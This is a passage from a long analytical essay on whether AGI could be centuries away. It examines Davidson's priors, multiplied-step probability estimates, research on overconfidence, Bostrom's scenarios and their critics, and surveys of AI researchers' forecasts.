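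One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, calls the method useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning and gives no information about later trials. It is odd to assume, as Davidson's simple model does, that AGI had the same underlying chance of arriving in 1957 as in any other year. Davidson also tested a more realistic model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chance of AGI starts much lower, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided that both models give the same chance of success in the first hundred years and make no assumption about how many steps remain.

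The calculation also leaves out nearly everything that people have learned about AI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort the field was making and whether AGI existed yet. This person would not know, for example, that machines can write software. Such evidence of progress should raise the estimate, but how much is a matter of judgement.

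Measuring effort instead of years also changes the estimate. For AGI by 2036, Davidson's central estimate was 4% when each calendar year counted as an attempt, 8% when the measure was researchers' time, and 15% when it was computing power. The last two were higher because researchers' time and computing power had both been growing fast. The weighted result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. Cold Takes, a blog that summarised the report, gives 13% for 2060. But effort cannot keep growing for ever. If the number of researchers stops growing in 2100, the version based on their time gives a 35% to 60% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years of work. These numbers give real support to the expectation that AGI will take centuries, but they don't justify certainty.

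### Low estimates from many steps

Another way to reach a very low probability is to list everything that must happen before AGI exists, estimate the chance of each step, and multiply the estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for "transformative" AGI, which they define as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Their ten steps are roughly as follows, each with its estimated chance if the earlier ones succeed.

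| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
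| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that even 3% is unlikely, and that getting above 10% requires unreasonably high figures.

The product of many probabilities is very sensitive to small changes in each one. If ten steps each have a 60% chance, the combined probability is about 0.6%, but at 85% each it is about 20%. Most people would find it hard to say whether a future event they know little about has a 60% or an 85% chance, yet the choice changes the result more than thirtyfold.

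Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the method can go wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures, he should have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances of passing the other two should rise. To estimate the later stages properly, Silver would have had to imagine a world in which Trump had already surprised him four times. Arbital notes that this is hard to do even for people who know they should.

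Some items on a list may also not be necessary for the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth. People also tend to choose middling probabilities when they are unsure, so a longer list produces a lower overall probability for almost any subject.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an online discussion of the paper, contains a long exchange about whether the paper makes these mistakes. One critic called the estimate unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it requires too many separate things to go right, when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a student takes five tests and has an even chance of scoring above average on each. If the results are independent, the chance of scoring above average on all five is only 3%, but the chance of an above-average total is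 about 50%. Similarly, better algorithms could reduce the need for cheap chips, and AI that is good at research could help design robots. The critic later withdrew part of the objection because the paper's cost estimate does allow for algorithms more efficient than the brain, but still could not tell what some of the other percentages represented.

One of the paper's two authors replied that the estimates were already conditional. The pair had assumed, for example, that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world does today. They had also kept the steps general, so that none depended on a particular algorithm. The author was open to a higher figure for learning speed, but pointed to self-driving cars, which have learned more slowly than human teenagers despite enormous investment. A car has to gather much of its experience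 on real roads, whereas a program can play millions of games of Go against itself in simulation.

This reply addresses the conditional probabilities better than the alternative routes. The author agreed that an AI might first become excellent at AI research and then use what it had learned to master other tasks. If so, several of the steps could be achieved together, and it is hard to know whether the percentages account for this enough.

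Multiplying conditional probabilities is still useful. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error lies in the inputs. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends a step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman wanted it to work, so the low result did not come from a wish to reject it. He also argues that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, considers the method doomed and says he has never used it. That seems too strong, since a list of optimistic alternatives can mislead just as badly. Ten supposedly independent routes to AGI, at 5% each, give a 40% chance that at least one works, and it is easy to raise that figure by adding more routes.

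Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not claim that AGI is centuries away. They expect stunning advances by 2043 and think transformative AGI is substantially more likely after that. A war or depression that delayed research by ten years could easily push AGI past 2043, but would hardly affect whether it arrived by 2226. For ten steps to multiply to 1% by 2226, each would need an average chance of only 63%, even with two hundred years to complete it and all the earlier steps already done.

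### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

All of these calculations depend on someone's judgment of how sure they are, and psychologists have studied how good people are at this. In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. When participants said they were completely certain, they were wrong roughly one time in five. In another experiment, participants chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. Answers given at odds of a million to one were correct only about 90% of the time. Participants were willing to bet money on their stated odds, so they seem to have meant them.

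Later work complicates this finding. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and co-authors (1991) specified conditions under which overconfidence appears, disappears or turns into underconfidence. If an experimenter picks unusually tricky questions, people will look overconfident even if their confidence would suit typical questions. People also tend to be most overconfident on the hardest tasks and slightly underconfident on very easy ones.

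Practice with feedback makes a large difference to overconfidence. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. A weather forecaster who says there is a 90% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and gets this kind of feedback hundreds of times a year. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2226 at 1% is working on a very hard question and will never get any feedback.

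The experiments bear more on P(A), the confidence that someone has in an argument, than on how often dismissals of AGI are wrong. If people who feel certain are often wrong about which of two causes of death is more common, then feeling certain that a proof is correct is poor evidence that P(A) should be 98% or 99%. The laboratory figures do not show that one in ten confident dismissals of AGI must be wrong, because the participants were mostly not experts and a trivia question with two possible answers is quite unlike a forecast of a technology.

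### Where humility stops

Taken too far, this reasoning would make it impossible to dismiss anything. We can't give every strange claim at least a few per cent just because any argument might be flawed and anyone can be wrong. If twenty people each predict a different date for the end of the world, and a listener gives each prediction a 10% chance, the probabilities add up to an impossible 200%.

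The formula from Ord and colleagues does not lead to this result, because it depends on both the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of the event if it is, and the second can also be tiny. If a statistician's proof that a certain lottery ticket will probably lose contains a mistake, the ticket is still one of ten million. Doubting an argument against a claim, out of humility, is therefore not a reason to believe the claim. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure but still very small.

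Davidson considers whether the method based on past failure would give too much probability to "crazy events", such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. It would if one used the same inputs for them as for AGI. But the estimate for the philosopher's stone should be lower because people searched for it for centuries, no serious scientific field is now looking for it, and there are good reasons to think it impossible. AGI is a central aim of a large and well-funded field, most relevant experts regard it as feasible in principle, and human beings already show that a physical system can have general intelligence. A sceptic has to answer these reasons for a higher starting probability.

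Some other speculative technologies are harder to distinguish from AGI. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests that the same prior should apply to medical advances that extend life faster than people age, to mind reading, and to highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Perhaps it should, since a 16% or 35% chance of some of these within two hundred years doesn't seem absurd. But high probabilities for many such projects at once would imply more breakthroughs than history makes plausible. Ten transformative technologies with a 1% chance each per year would produce about one success a decade, and Davidson expects fewer than half that many. He treats this as a rough reason to keep the first-year chance for AGI below 1 in 100.

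Philosophers call a related worry Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens a disaster so vast that even a minute probability of it seems to oblige the listener to pay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess extreme risks, replies that the comparison doesn't fit AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But a mugger could also claim a high probability, so the reply depends on whether the claims about AI rest on reasons that other people can examine.

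Very low probabilities are also much easier to defend over short periods. Nobody will build a city on Mars in the next five years, because the rockets, habitats and supply lines would have to exist first, and they don't. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks AI still lacks some essential ability, such as long-term memory or competence in the physical world, might reasonably give AGI a tiny chance of arriving next year. To give it a tiny chance of arriving by 2226, they would need a reason to believe the ability will still be missing after two hundred years of work.

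## Bostrom's scenarios and what they show

Bostrom has written about the arrival of advanced AI since the 1990s, mostly through scenario analysis. He describes ways it could happen, works out what each would require, and asks what would have to be true for all of them to fail. This is useful for anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away, because they have to name what will stop it from arriving sooner. His first paper on the subject also came close to giving a date, so part of it can now be checked.

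### The 1998 estimates

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He started with hardware. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and carry perhaps 5 bits each. The brain's processing power is then

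10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

operations per second, which he rounded down to 10^17. He thought the true figure could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and much of their activity may be redundant. The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out how much computing power a program needs to detect edges in an image, as the retina does, and had scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec's answer was 10^14, a thousand times less.

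The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. That speed had to double about six times to reach Moravec's figure and about sixteen times to reach the higher one. Bostrom assumed one doubling every 12 to 18 months, in line with Moore's law, the observed tendency of computing power to grow exponentially.

| Requirement | Estimate in 1998 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
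| A supercomputer with 10^14 operations per second | 2004 to 2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| A supercomputer with 10^17 operations per second | 2015 to 2024 | Reached in 2018 |
| Enough neuroscience to copy the brain's basic principles | About 2012 | Missed |
| Superintelligence | By about 2033 | Still open |

Bostrom's hardware dates were good, but they depend on how much biological detail a machine has to reproduce. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that simulating a whole brain in as much detail as the Swiss Blue Brain project intended would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, about 200 times his higher estimate.

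Bostrom proposed creating the software by copying the brain's learning methods, and said that neuroscientists might learn enough about them in fifteen years, which he called "a wild guess". The flexibility of the cortex encouraged him. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different tasks, a machine may need only a few learning rules and a suitable starting structure, rather than a separate design for every ability.

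Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, would scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, and he looked to learning rules closer to the brain's. Engineers have since used backpropagation to train the enormous networks behind today's language models. He was right that general learning methods and more computing power would achieve far more than hand-written rules, but wrong about which learning method would succeed. A sceptic could have shown in detail why his preferred route would fail and still been badly surprised by the progress of AI.

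Bostrom also attributed AI's early failures to weak computers. Computers became cheaper between the 1960s and the 1980s, but researchers' spending on them fell just as fast, from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations. For decades, researchers therefore worked with about a million operations per second, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. If human-level AI was out of reach on such machines, those years hardly count as attempts, and Davidson's calculation from past failures gives them too much weight. But this explanation covers only the early decades. Supercomputers passed even the higher estimate in 2018, and by most definitions AGI still did not exist eight years later.

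In 2008 Bostrom added a postscript explaining that by "case" he had meant the reasons in favour, without denying that there were reasons against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. So he was not predicting that it would probably arrive by then, even in the paper where he came closest to giving a date.

### Five critics in *Futures*

The journal *Futures* published *When Machines Outsmart Humans* in 2003 with five commentaries. In this shorter article, Bostrom dropped the fifteen-year guess and said that nobody could rigorously work out how long the software would take, including people who are confident it will take extremely long. He argued that anyone who describes the world of 2050 and leaves out human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false".

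In his reply to the commentaries, Bostrom reduced the argument to three claims:

1. There is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart humans within 50 years.
2. This would have immense consequences in many areas of human concern.
3. The scenario therefore deserves serious attention.

The first claim is stronger than the article's conclusion that nobody had grounds to dismiss the possibility. A 5% chance, for example, would be too high to dismiss but hardly substantial. Bostrom showed that the hardware was coming and described two plausible ways to get the software. That is a good reason not to dismiss human-level AI by 2050, but it doesn't establish a probability, and Bostrom didn't give one.

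Ellen Jenkins accepted the third claim but rejected the first. She thought Bostrom had mistaken progress on AI's modest, practical goals for progress towards autonomous, highly intelligent beings. Bostrom answered that he knew most researchers had modest goals and that his argument did not depend on their having larger ones. Jenkins was also astonished that Bostrom considered input and output trivial to solve with cameras and robot arms. He replied that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal minds with far less information than a computer can receive. This is a good answer about what a mind needs to develop, but it doesn't show that a robot with excellent cameras will be able to help someone out of bed. Brooks's experience suggests that this is much harder than attaching the cameras.

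Two of Jenkins's other objections rested on misreadings. Bostrom used processing power to estimate the hardware that human thought might require, not to measure intelligence. He also did not assume that thinking is purely logical. If emotions help people think, a machine modelled on the brain would have something that serves the same function.

Jerry Ravetz argued most directly against the first claim. Anyone familiar with the failures of large computer systems, he thought, would stop fantasising about machines that get smarter and smarter. As software grows, its bugs and bulk can cancel the gains from faster chips. Bostrom replied that this applies at most to classical AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand and one mistake can break the whole system. Brains work well in many conditions even though their parts are unreliable and somewhat haphazardly arranged, so a machine built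 on similar principles should tolerate errors too. The later success of neural networks supports his reply. In any case, Ravetz gave a reason to expect delays, and he would have needed a much stronger argument to show that engineers will be unable to solve the problem for centuries.

The other three commentators mostly said little about the date. Steve Fuller seemed to accept that the machines might be built, but argued that knowledge changes history only when a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use it. Bostrom replied that AI programs are cheap to copy, and that even a few of them could invent things that affect everyone. Rakesh Kapoor considered the technology undesirable and asked whether it would end poverty, war and environmental destruction. Bostrom thought this standard was too high, since even a small contribution to solving one of these problems could be very valuable.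 Graham Molitor seemed to agree with the main claims. None of the five commentators gave reasons to be nearly certain that human-level AI would not be achieved.

### A book about superintelligence, without a date

By the time he wrote *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) was openly sceptical of predicted dates. He observed that forecasters in the 1940s often put human-level machines about twenty years away, and that many forecasters still did. Twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to get attention, far enough off for several unknown breakthroughs to occur, and perhaps about as long as the rest of the forecaster's career. But repeated disappointment shows only that the problem was harder than the pioneers believed, not how much harder it was or how much of the difficulty remains.

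The typical expert in Bostrom's survey with Müller gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2075. Bostrom was more cautious and thought that a 10% chance of HLMI still not existing in 2075, or even in 2100, was too low. He concluded from the surveys only that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and some chance of arriving much earlier or much later.

According to *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, Bostrom considered AI the most plausible route to superintelligence. He also discussed emulated brains running at high speed, genetic enhancement of humans, brain–machine interfaces, and vast networks of people and machines. He was doubtful about brain implants, arguing in a passage reproduced in *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* that improving a healthy brain is likely to be far harder than treating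 a damaged one, and that people could get most of the benefits in easier ways.

Of these routes, only AI and brain emulation lead directly to a machine with human-level abilities. Genetic enhancement and implants would produce cleverer people, and a network would make people cleverer as a group. None of these would be an AGI, although such people might build one sooner.

Bostrom's latest work on timing is about a different question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, considering only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without it. With it, medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy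 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. More elaborate versions allow for safety research that lowers the risk over time. Many of them favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The model assumes that people can choose to launch, so it provides no evidence about when that choice will exist. A reader who expects AGI in 2300 could accept every line of the mathematics.

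### Four futures for humanity

The broadest version of Bostrom's reasoning is about technology in general. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the possible long-term futures into four families:

- **Extinction.** Humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
- **Recurrent collapse.** Civilisation falls and recovers over and over again.
- **Plateau.** Technology levels off, either near its present state or somewhat above it.
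- **Posthumanity.** Technology or economic growth radically changes the human condition, for instance by making lives vastly longer.

He connects them with what he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research funding may change the order in which technologies are developed, but a neglected technology gets easier to develop as general knowledge and instruments improve, until a tiny effort is enough.

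Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture is true by definition. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people could develop a certain technology but never did, while research elsewhere continued.

Bostrom thinks a permanent plateau is unlikely, and his reasons are the part of the paper most relevant to AGI. The laws of physics seem to allow technologies that would transform human life. Difficulty alone is also a poor explanation, because even a long series of feasible steps eventually ends. A lasting technical barrier would require something like enormously complex systems that fail if any part is wrong, and that nobody can build by trial and error or test piece by piece. It would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. The remaining explanation is that people decide to stop. They would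 have to agree everywhere, leave no country or underground group able to continue, and keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years. If they enforced it with mind control or total surveillance, those technologies might themselves transform the human condition.

The other two families of scenarios without posthumanity also have demanding requirements. Recurrent collapse can continue indefinitely only if something brings down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone, and no civilisation learns to overcome it. Bostrom expects such a cycle to end eventually in extinction or escape. He takes extinction more seriously than recurrent collapse, citing the philosopher John Leslie, who put its probability at 30% over five centuries. But Bostrom warns that scholars who see severe threats may be more likely to write books about them.

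These arguments are weaker against the claim that AGI is centuries away than they first seem. The conjecture has no time limit, so it would still be true if AGI arrived in the year 12000. Bostrom himself sets timescales aside when he discusses plateaus, and he asks doubters whether they mean that a technology is impossible or only slow: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?" Someone who expects AGI in 2500 can answer that it is only slow. A long series of feasible steps could easily delay AGI past 2226, even though it cannot explain why AGI would never come. A ban would only need to last two centuries to have the same effect, and a collapsed civilisation could still recover, as long as it did so late.

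### What two centuries without AGI would require

The same approach can be adapted to a fixed period. Suppose that nobody has built an AGI by 2226. At least one of the following must then be true:

- Civilisation fails. A catastrophe ends advanced research before anyone builds an AGI, and the survivors do not recover in time.
- Research stalls. Society survives, but the money, computing power or interest runs out.
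- People prevent it, through a ban that holds until 2226.
- Two centuries of research are not enough, because AGI is impossible or too difficult.

These scenarios cover every case, because if civilisation lasts, research continues and nobody prevents AGI, but it still does not exist, then the research was not enough.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. Each chance in the middle column assumes that none of the conditions above it has occurred, so no possible future is counted twice.

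| Condition | Chance if none of the above occurs | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation fails | 8% | 8.0% |
| Research stalls | 5% | 4.6% |
| People prevent AGI | 10% | 8.7% |
| Two centuries of research are not enough | 20% | 15.7% |
| **No AGI by 2226** | | **37%** |

This leaves AGI with a chance of 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 63%. Ruling it out requires a 99% chance that at least one of the four conditions prevents it. If the first three chances stay the same, the fourth has to rise from 20% to 98.7%. A much more pessimistic sceptic might triple the first three, to 24%, 15% and 30%, but would still need 97.8% for the fourth. Pessimism about society therefore makes very little difference to how sure a sceptic must be that the research will fail, unless that pessimism is extreme. If all four chances were equal, each would have to be about 68%.

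The first three conditions also have to occur before AGI arrives. A treaty signed in 2100 cannot prevent a machine built in 2060. Let h be the annual chance of AGI while research continues, and c the annual chance of an event that stops the research until at least 2226. If both are small and constant, the chance of AGI within T years is roughly

h/(h + c) × (1 − e^(−(h + c)T)).

If the annual chance of AGI (h) is about 1 in 290 and the annual chance of a research-ending event (c) is zero, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 200 years. Raising c to 1 in 1,000 lowers this only to 46%. Lowering it to 1% would require a c of roughly 30%. If the whole 50% fell in the second century, a c of 3% would be enough, but research would then have only about a 5% chance of surviving the first hundred years.

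Deliberate prevention is probably the most interesting of the three scenarios because it depends on choices people are already debating. In 1998 Bostrom thought that profit and military competition would easily overcome resistance to developing AI up to human level, but that strong political opposition to going further was conceivable. His 2026 paper responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty with no end date. Bostrom reads them as seeming to favour building superintelligence eventually. Such a ban could last a long time, so 10% may be too low. But a sceptic who relies on it is predicting politics and should not present that prediction as a finding about how difficult AGI is to build.

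The table has the same weakness as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps, since each obstacle added to the list lowers the calculated chance of AGI. The probabilities are also hard to separate, because one major war could damage civilisation, drain research budgets and lead to a ban. The 63% is therefore not a reliable estimate. The table is more useful for identifying which beliefs someone is relying on when they say AGI is centuries away.

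### Shared obstacles and vivid stories

If there are several routes to AGI, it is less likely that all of them will fail. How much less depends on whether they face the same obstacles. Suppose there are five routes, each with an 80% chance of failing over two centuries. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33%. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that a single obstacle blocks every route, and that otherwise each fails half the time. Each route still has an 80% chance of failing, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But the chance that all of them fail is now

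0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^5 ≈ 61%.

The second calculation is probably closer to the truth. Machine learning and brain emulation both run on computers and need a great deal of computing power. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that no computer can reproduce human intelligence, both would fail. A long list of routes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But to reach 98% in this example, a sceptic has to be about 98% sure of the shared obstacle, and so has to say what it is. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, points out that even the leading experts do not yet understand well how AI or the brain works, and that any reasonable probability should reflect this. It is hard to be 98% sure of any obstacle when so little is understood.

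Scenarios can also mislead by being vivid. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of the events in it. In one of their experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but the second group gave the higher probability because the invasion gave them a reason to imagine the break.

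In his reply to critics, Bostrom describes how early AIs might design molecular assemblers, machines that copy themselves and manufacture computers, food, spaceships and weapons. These details help readers picture immense consequences, but each one makes the whole story less likely. AGI by any route is more probable than AGI by brain emulation, which is more probable than AGI by brain emulation followed by molecular assemblers.

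The effect can just as easily make a long delay feel more likely. A detailed account of a war over Taiwan that destroys the world's best chip factories can do this, and so can splitting "no AGI" into four separate conditions. One safeguard is to estimate the probability of the broad outcome first, then add up the probabilities of the detailed cases and see whether the two agree. If someone gives AGI a 5% chance by 2226 but can assign only 40% to everything that might stop it, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

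### Objections to an intelligence explosion

The best-known criticisms of Bostrom are about what happens after AI reaches human level. He expects superintelligence to follow fairly soon, because machines could then help to design better machines. In his 2014 book he expresses the speed of this process as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose the AI does most of the design work, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI for some constant k, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt = kI², and intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion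 to I, the intelligence terms cancel, and intelligence grows linearly.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the second case, in which Bostrom's model has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months and becoming infinite after 18. To support the assumption that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom cites Moore's law and supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research. Performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding had also improved at best linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

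Thorstad also gives more general reasons to doubt explosive growth. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Energy, materials and the laws of physics impose further limits. Thorstad concludes that explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not supplied the extraordinary evidence it needs.

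These are serious objections to the idea that superintelligence would appear within months of AGI, but they do little to support the view that AGI itself is centuries away. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Two other doubts that Brundage reports also do little to support that view. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is too widely distributed for one AI project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might stop both humans and machines at a similar level, but computers that were as smart as people and had faster access to knowledge would still be AGI.

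Diminishing returns could also slow the remaining work towards AGI, so a sceptic might raise the fourth probability in the table. But physical limits are a much weaker objection to human-level AI than to AI far above that level, since the human brain already works within tight limits on size and energy.

### Why no date follows

Bostrom could estimate a date for the hardware because he had a trend to extend and a target for it to reach. He had neither for the software, so he had to guess. A scenario in which researchers learn how the brain learns and then build a machine that learns the same way is equally coherent whether they finish in 2040 or 2240. Adding more scenarios doesn't help to choose between these dates, because the scenarios contain no information about how long the missing discoveries will take.

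The scenarios can expose unsupported certainty. A person who rules out AGI until 2226 has to believe, with 99% confidence, that at least one of the four conditions will hold. If they expect civilisation and research to continue and can't name an obstacle that blocks every route, their confidence has no visible basis. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2035 must likewise explain why none of the conditions will hold even for nine years, and it is easy to imagine research taking longer than that. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, reports similar advice from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser in its summary of a related essay. He thought people should not be confident either that human-level AI would take less than thirty years or that it would take more than a hundred.

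Some people who accept this uncertainty still give a central date. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote the work on flawed arguments and improbable risks, gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months, but he also had several reasons to think AGI might be more than a decade away. Scenarios can explain why his range is so wide, but he also had to judge how quickly AI is advancing to put the median at 2038 rather than 2138.

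## Surveys of AI researchers

Ord's median of 2038 is one person's judgement. Surveys collect such judgements from hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, and news reports usually give only the median date. But the median is a poor guide to whether researchers have ruled out AGI for centuries, because it stays the same whether the later half answer 2080 or 3080. The late answers and the answers of "never" are more informative.

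### What lies behind a median of 2040

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. One group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of its members were critical of grand claims about the field. Another had attended conferences in Oxford on AGI and wanted AI research to return to that goal. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. For each of the three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), respondents could name any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

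| Group | Replies | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% | Mean year for 90% | Standard deviation for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 2247 | 515 years |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 2130 | 202 years |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 2292 | 675 years |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |
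| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years |

Participants in the AGI conferences made up 42% of the respondents and strongly influenced the overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance. In the other three groups, the median was 2048 or 2050.

Among the most-cited authors, the mean year for a 90% chance is almost a century later than the median. Nobody could answer earlier than 2012, but answers could be thousands of years away, and a few very late ones pull the mean up. The standard deviation of 342 years can't mean that most answers fell within 342 years of 2168, since that range starts in 1826. A single late answer can produce a standard deviation this large. If 28 people had answered 2070 and one had answered 3900, it would be about 340 years.

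These averages leave out everyone who ticked "never", including the 28 people who did so for a 90% chance. If the other 142 all named a year, half of them (71) answered 2075 or earlier, which is 42% of all 170 respondents. Counting "never" as later than any year therefore moves the median for a 90% chance past 2075. It hardly changes the median for a 50% chance, because only seven people ticked "never" there.

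The dates given for a 10% chance are better evidence of who had ruled HLMI out. Among the most-cited authors, those dates had a mean of 2034 and a standard deviation of 33 years. In a group of 29, no single answer can be more than about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean, so everyone who named a year gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by about 2210. Only two people in all four groups ticked "never" for a 10% chance, so at most two of the most-cited authors who answered the question can have ruled out HLMI for two hundred years.

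When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, about 18% of respondents, or roughly thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 10%. Perhaps many of the thirty skipped the question about dates, or meant something weaker than the option they ticked.

### How many say "never"

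The share of researchers who say "never" varies widely with the question. Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the field's founding workshop. The organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said never.

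| Poll | What respondents were judging | "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 2006 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 10% chance of HLMI | 1.2% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 50% chance of HLMI | 4.1% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 90% chance of HLMI | 16.5% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Achieving superintelligence | 25% |

The Dartmouth question set a very high standard, because "every other aspect" of intelligence could include emotion or conscious experience, which a machine may not need to do a job. It also required a single answer, so someone who thought machines had a 40% chance of ever succeeding could reasonably choose "never" while being far from ruling success out. At the same conference, only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, so many of those who answered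 "never" to the broader question must have had another obstacle in mind.

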